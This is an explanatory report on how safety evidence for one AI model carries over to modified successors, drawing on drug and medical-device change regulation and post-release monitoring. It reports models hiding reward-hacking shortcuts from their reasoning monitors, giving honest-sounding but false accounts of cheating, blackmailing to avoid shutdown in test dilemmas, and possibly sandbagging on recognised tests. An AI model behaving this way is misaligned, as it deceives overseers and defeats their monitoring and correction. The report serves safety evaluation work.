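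Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that the model's use of words related to shortcuts fell by 61 per cent over the course of training, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run without the accidental penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop. The penalty affected one small run, which produced no released model.

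The model would have appeared to improve on a bridging test that relied on its reasoning. If shortcuts increased at the same rate as the telltale features, which is only a rough guide, there would be 26 per cent more of them at the end than at the start.

| Shortcuts | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

A test that counted only mentioned shortcuts would show a fall of 10 per cent, and one that counted suspicious words would show the full 61 per cent. Both would miss that unmentioned shortcuts had quadrupled. In general,

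measured rate = true rate × share mentioned

so a comparison of A with C is fair only if both models mention the same share of their shortcuts. C's different reward could easily change that share.

Even without such an accident, written reasoning may become less informative from one model to the next. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what it writes in its reasoning better than any current model, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the test for it didn't exist yet.

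A model's description of its own finished work can mislead in the same way. When an automated grader marked some of Claude Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, peralice at first suspected errors in the grader, because the model's explanations sounded honest. peralice then looked more closely and found that the numbers in the explanations didn't match those in the code.

The developer should therefore check what each model did, not only what it wrote. It could give A and C tasks with known shortcuts, inspect the resulting code for shortcuts, and calculate what share of them each model mentioned. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, has built probes that detect an internal signal accompanying reward hacking. These probes could help if they work on C as well as A.

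### How far good training spreads

Good behaviour can also spread beyond the training examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, and the team concluded that it did not adequately cover situations where the model used tools.

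Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the example responses also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1 per cent.

The team trained another version of the same model on a data set one twenty-eighth the size, in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice. This version matched the earlier one on the fictional dilemmas and did better in a broader automated audit. Training on near-copies of the test had improved the test score without improving behaviour in general. C's developer should therefore tell reviewers how closely C's training resembled the test before treating a good score as evidence.

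In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. In a separate test of such documents, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks about avoiding harm. But the main worry about C is that it would learn to cheat if its reward encouraged cheating, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would prevent this.

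Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement rather than the result of one experiment. It doesn't contradict the May findings, because the team's first data sets also generalised poorly and the successful ones took a lot of trial and error.

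A training method that works on one model may also do little for another. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that used reinforcement learning to encourage traits such as truthfulness. They reproduced its main results on the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect their synthetic data were not good enough for those models, which also had less room to improve. C's developer therefore can't assume that the method that made A honest will work on C.

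Better theory might eventually make such effects predictable. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. If the method works well enough on large models, developers could use it to judge before testing which habits a new reward is likely to change, much as drug companies use E5's list.

### If A and C tie on every benchmark

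Now suppose that A and C get the same score on every capability benchmark. The table shows a proposed way to divide the evidence in A's safety case.

| Evidence about A | Does it carry over to C? | What to check on C |
|---|---|---|
| A can't do a dangerous task even with expert help | Mostly | Whether C's scores show its full ability, especially on long tasks |
| Identity checks keep out unauthorised users | Yes | Whether C's users can reach it by another route |
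| Filters catch dangerous answers | Partly | The filters' performance on C's answers and its use of tools |
| Monitors catch cheating in A's reasoning | No | The share of known shortcuts that C mentions |
| A refuses harmful requests | No | Refusals in chat and during long tasks |
| A is honest and stays within its task | No | Long tasks with tools, unlike those used in training |

Capability evidence transfers best, because a model can't cause a harm that is beyond its abilities, whatever its goals. But this evidence still depends somewhat on propensity. If C recognises a test and deliberately does badly, tied scores don't show equal ability. The developer can look for hidden ability by fine-tuning C on the dangerous task and seeing whether its score jumps.

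For the propensity claims, A's results should get a weight of zero in the earlier borrowing formula. The developer would then need about 3,000 independent tests of C without a failure to show that its failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. The measured rate also depends on whether each test is a single question or a whole task. If C had a 1-in-10,000 chance of doing something unsafe at each step, it would do so in about 2 per cent of tasks with 200 independent steps (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰). A model with the same rate per answer would look about 200 times safer if it were tested on single questions.

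The closest drug comparison is a new compound that improves the same blood test as an older drug but acts on a different target. Like statins, Pfizer's torcetrapib improved cholesterol levels, but it did so by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood. In a trial of 15,067 patients, all taking a statin, torcetrapib lowered LDL, the harmful kind of cholesterol, by a further 25 per cent and raised HDL, the supposedly protective kind, by 72 per cent. But 93 patients given torcetrapib died, compared with 59 of those not given it, and Pfizer abandoned the drug in December 2006.

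Pfizer could reuse what earlier trials had established about heart disease and how to measure heart attacks, but not the evidence that lowering LDL with a statin saves lives. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, and a later CETP blocker, anacetrapib, modestly reduced heart attacks without increasing deaths. The harm therefore probably came from something torcetrapib did besides blocking CETP. BIA 10-2474 had the same target as drugs that people tolerated, but its harm probably also came from something besides its action on that target. Giving C the same reward as A would therefore not be enough to prove C safe either.

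Pfizer chose torcetrapib's target and could measure in the blood how well the drug blocked it, but C's developer, who chose C's reward, has no comparable measurement of the goals C acquired. C is less like torcetrapib than like a compound that a company selected because it did well in a screening test, without knowing what it acts on in the body.

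## Changes agreed in advance and monitoring after release

Retesting every version of a model is slow, and arguing each time that the new version resembles the old one relies heavily on judgement. A developer that knows roughly what it will change can instead agree with a regulator beforehand which changes it may make and which tests each one must pass. That way, they decide how much difference is acceptable before anyone has seen the results or is under pressure to meet a release date.

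### Change protocols for drugs

Drug companies already agree on manufacturing changes with regulators in advance. ICH's 2019 Q12 guideline separates the features of a process that a company can't change without telling the regulator, called established conditions, from details that it may change under its own quality system. The company can also submit a change management protocol for a change it expects to make.

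Suppose a company plans to open a second factory in three years. It writes a protocol that describes the move and its risks, and lists the tests that batches from the new factory must pass, with limits for each. The regulator can approve the protocol before the factory exists. If the batches fall within the limits, the company reports the change by a quicker route than usual, and in some cases can start selling without waiting for another approval. If a batch fails, or the company also changes something the protocol doesn't cover, the ordinary rules apply.

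Q12 covers only manufacturing and quality controls, so a company can't use it to get a drug approved for a new disease or a higher dose. It works best when the company knows which properties of the product matter to patients and can set limits for them years ahead.

### The FDA's plans for AI devices

For medical devices that use AI, the FDA agrees to changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The first plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) sets out the plan's three parts. A description of modifications lists the planned changes. A modification protocol explains how the company will manage data, retrain the software, test it and release the update.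 An impact assessment covers how the changes could affect safety and effectiveness. The company submits the plan with its application, so the FDA can authorise the device and the planned changes together.

This example adapts one from the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices, with invented figures. A company sells software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The software detects 90 per cent of these episodes. The plan lets the company retrain the software on data from more hospitals to reduce false alarms, provided that the lower 95 per cent confidence bound on detection stays above 88 per cent. In a fresh test, a retrained version detects 905 of 1,000 episodes and sounds fewer false alarms. The lower bound is 89.0 per cent, so the company can release the new version without a new application.

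Another retrained version catches just as many episodes and can also warn staff 15 minutes before one begins. The plan excludes this version, even though it may be the better product. Staff would start treating patients who still look well, and the plan contains no test of how often the early warnings are right or how false warnings affect patients.

A plan should also limit the number of attempts, or at least require the company to report them all. A version that detects exactly 88 per cent of episodes has about a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. If the company tests twelve such versions, each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is 46 per cent (1 − 0.95¹²). Repeated attempts are a greater concern for AI than for factories because retraining a model costs little money.

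Congress guarded against one kind of drift when it authorised the plans in 2022. A company that claims its device is substantially equivalent to an older one must compare it with the version of the older device that the FDA reviewed, not a version changed later under a plan.

The insurer's monthly retraining of model A would suit such a plan because the letters and training settings stay much the same. The developer could fix the tests and margins in advance, with the original A as the reference. Successor B would not suit such a plan, because nobody can set a limit in advance for an unforeseen ability. The developer could easily describe C's new reward beforehand, but not its effect on C's honesty, so a cautious plan would exclude all changes of reward.

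### When another company updates the model

In August 2026 the FDA asked for views on medical devices built on generative AI. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the agency's discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The paper proposes no change of policy and leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to carry out its ideas. The FDA has little experience with such devices. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorised any, although Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that it cleared a narrow language-model function in December 2025.

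Many such devices will run on a general-purpose model that another company owns and can change at any time. The FDA is considering responses that range from a note in the device maker's own records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Either way, the maker first has to know about the change. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as ways to find out. Innolitics, which helps companies through FDA review, advises makers to negotiate a fixed model version and notice of changes, and has suggested rerunning a test every night.

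A nightly test would catch large changes quickly. Suppose it uses 200 new cases each night, the device normally gets 1 per cent of them wrong, and the maker investigates after any night with seven or more errors. Chance alone would trigger an investigation about once in eight months. An update that tripled the error rate would trigger one within five nights about 92 per cent of the time. But an update that added one dangerous answer per 100,000 requests would hardly affect the results.

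The FDA also asks about a "Foundation Model Device Master File". The model's developer would give the FDA confidential information, and device makers could refer to it in their applications with the developer's permission. Innolitics lists possible contents, including the origin of the training data, known failures in healthcare and a commitment to announce updates. The lawyer Brigid Bondoc told MedTech Dive that the idea is comparable to existing files for drugs. A maker of gel capsules may not want to reveal its recipe to the drug company that buys them, but the FDA needs the recipe to assess the drug.

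Filing would be voluntary and would not authorise the model for any medical use. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective. It would have to do so without access to the file, which the FDA could read. The FDA asks what would make the scheme useful, given that the developer may have little incentive to disclose anything.

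### Less evidence before release and more after it

The most important question in the paper is whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device in return for stronger monitoring. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes three kinds of monitoring under consideration: repeating the original benchmarks, having clinicians review a sample of real cases, and watching for a decline in performance.

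Innolitics strongly favours the trade. It argues that a study before approval tests one version of a device on one group of patients, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. Its clients would also save money by paying for less evidence before they earn revenue. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is more sceptical that the FDA will follow through. The agency has offered a similar trade in earlier guidance on other devices but, in Lenz's experience, has been reluctant to make it.

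Monitoring after release uses real cases, but patients bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. Suppose a device gives 10,000 answers a day and clinicians check ten of them. After 30 days without finding an error, they have checked 300 answers and can conclude that the error rate is probably below 1 per cent. By then the device has given 300,000 answers, and up to 3,000 of them could have been wrong without contradicting that conclusion. A study of 300 representative cases before release would have given the same bound without exposing patients to errors.

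Shadow deployment, another option in the FDA's paper, avoids much of this problem. The device runs on live cases, but nobody uses its output in patient care. An AI developer could run B on real requests while showing users only A's answers. B would have fewer clues that it was being tested, because the requests would be real. The method works less well for long conversations, because the user's next message would respond to A instead of B. It works worst for agents, because B couldn't take real actions, so the developer couldn't see what their consequences would be.

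The FDA received more than 500 widely differing comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Groups representing hospitals and doctors wanted developers to be accountable for safety and performance (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supported the FDA's idea of judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. But it asked for clear criteria and tests of specific tasks, and warned that companies would design around sharp boundaries between risk levels.

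Device makers had resisted new monitoring duties when the FDA previously asked about AI devices. MedTech Dive reported that one trade association thought locked models, which don't change by themselves after release, might not need monitoring. That is too lenient, because a locked model can still perform worse if its users' requests change or someone updates the records system that supplies its data.

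### What reopens an assessment under the EU Code

Measure 7.6 of the EU's Code of Practice describes when an existing assessment is no longer good enough, though the Code has no direct equivalent of a change control plan. A developer must update its safety report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case that the risks are acceptable. One example is a material change in capabilities, whether through further post-training, access to new tools or more inference compute (the computing power a model uses while it answers). Other examples include new uses of the model, serious incidents or near misses, and developments that cast doubt on the original tests. When the developer makes the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model.

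| | Drug change protocol | FDA change control plan | Measure 7.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company settles in advance | Tests and limits for a particular change | Tests and limits for a list of software changes | Nothing specific, though the Code gives examples of what reopens the assessment |
| Who judges whether a change qualifies | The regulator approves the criteria, and the company applies them | The FDA authorises the criteria, and the company applies them | The developer, subject to later enforcement |
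| What happens to an unlisted change | It follows the ordinary approval rules | It may need a new application | It needs a new assessment if it materially undermines the old one |

Unlike a change control plan, Measure 7.6 covers events outside the developer's control, such as an incident with a similar model. But the word "material" leaves the developer to decide how much change is too much, often shortly before a planned release. The developer could avoid making that decision under pressure by setting limits in the safety report beforehand. For example, the report might state that A's safety case holds for up to four times the tested inference compute if A's score on a given cyberattack test stays below a stated figure. The AI Office could then challenge that figure before the developer had any reason to want a particular result.

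### Safety cases that update continuously

Some researchers want software to keep the safety case current. Cârlan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers attach measurable indicators to the claims in a case, so that bad readings would show which claims need attention. Xiaofei Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes that software decide whether each new version may be released. Each piece of evidence would become a machine-readable record of the property tested, the method, the result, the conditions and a digital fingerprint of the model or data. Rules would then determine what happens to each record when a developer changes or combines components. If the resulting case broke the developer's safety policy, the software would block the release.

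One of Zhao's rules shows how such a system can avoid applying old evidence where it no longer holds. The claim that a data set contains no personal information is either true or false. Once a developer trains a model on the data, the relevant question becomes how easily someone can extract the data from the model. The system therefore replaces the original claim with a new one that needs its own test.

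Other rules are less reliable. Zhao suggests 60 per cent as a conservative estimate for a combination of two models that withstand attacks on 80 and 60 per cent of inputs. But if the pair succeeds only when both models do, the figure could be as low as 40 per cent, because the models may fail on different inputs. A rule for how refusals survive fine-tuning would be even harder to establish, since experiments on fine-tuned models have produced mixed results. Automation can quickly identify expired evidence, but someone still has to find out which rules are true.

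### Harms that monitoring can catch

Drug surveillance works best for harms that are rare, distinctive and quick to appear. The FDA approved RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, in August 1998. In its trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants developed a dangerous bowel blockage, compared with one of about 4,600 who received a placebo. These were too few cases to prove that the vaccine was responsible. After approval, doctors gave about 1.5 million doses in less than a year. By July 1999 they had reported 15 cases, most soon after vaccination, and health officials told them to stop using the vaccine. Later estimates put the risk at around one in 10,000. The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines each ran trials with more than 60,000 infants.

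A harm that looks like an ordinary illness is harder to catch. The painkiller rofecoxib raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, but these are so common in older people that doctors had little reason to blame the drug. Some studies of medical records raised suspicions, but Merck withdrew rofecoxib only in 2004, five years after its approval, when a trial found that 46 patients on the drug had suffered heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 on placebo.

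If an AI model gave slightly worse medical advice than its predecessor, the decline could go unnoticed in the same way. But unlike drug regulators, the developer can run a trial during ordinary use by sending a random half of requests to the old model and comparing the results.

Even good surveillance needs some people to suffer the harm first. If a regulator investigates after *k* reports, and a share *r* of cases leads to a report, the number of cases by then is about

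k / r

If it took five reports to start an investigation and one case in 20 were reported, there would be about 100 cases before anyone investigated. That number would be the same for a rarer harm, though it would take longer to reach.

That may be acceptable for a treatable side effect, but not if a single case could be an attack that kills thousands. For such harms, the developer has to stop the first case, so monitoring can help only by revealing warning signs. Near misses are useful for this, and Measure 7.6 rightly counts them. But a log of blocked requests shows how often people try and fail to misuse a model, and reveals little about the requests that got through. A developer could estimate the share that gets through by mixing its own disguised test requests into live traffic, though the estimate would cover only the kinds of disguise the developer had thought of.

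### Models that nobody can recall

Monitoring loses most of its value when a model's weights are public. The developer has no logs of what people do with their copies, so *r* is low and the first sign of trouble may be a news report. The developer can't recall the copies, so it can only warn people, help potential victims protect themselves and design the next model differently. A change control plan also does little to control changes, because anyone can alter the weights without following it.

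Developers could gain some evidence by offering a model on their own servers for several months before publishing the weights. This would reveal common faults while they could still fix them. It would not show what happens once people remove the model's refusals and run it without filters, which publishing the weights lets them do. For dangerous abilities, the safety case would have to assume from the start that those safeguards are gone, and the developer would need to test a version without them before publication.
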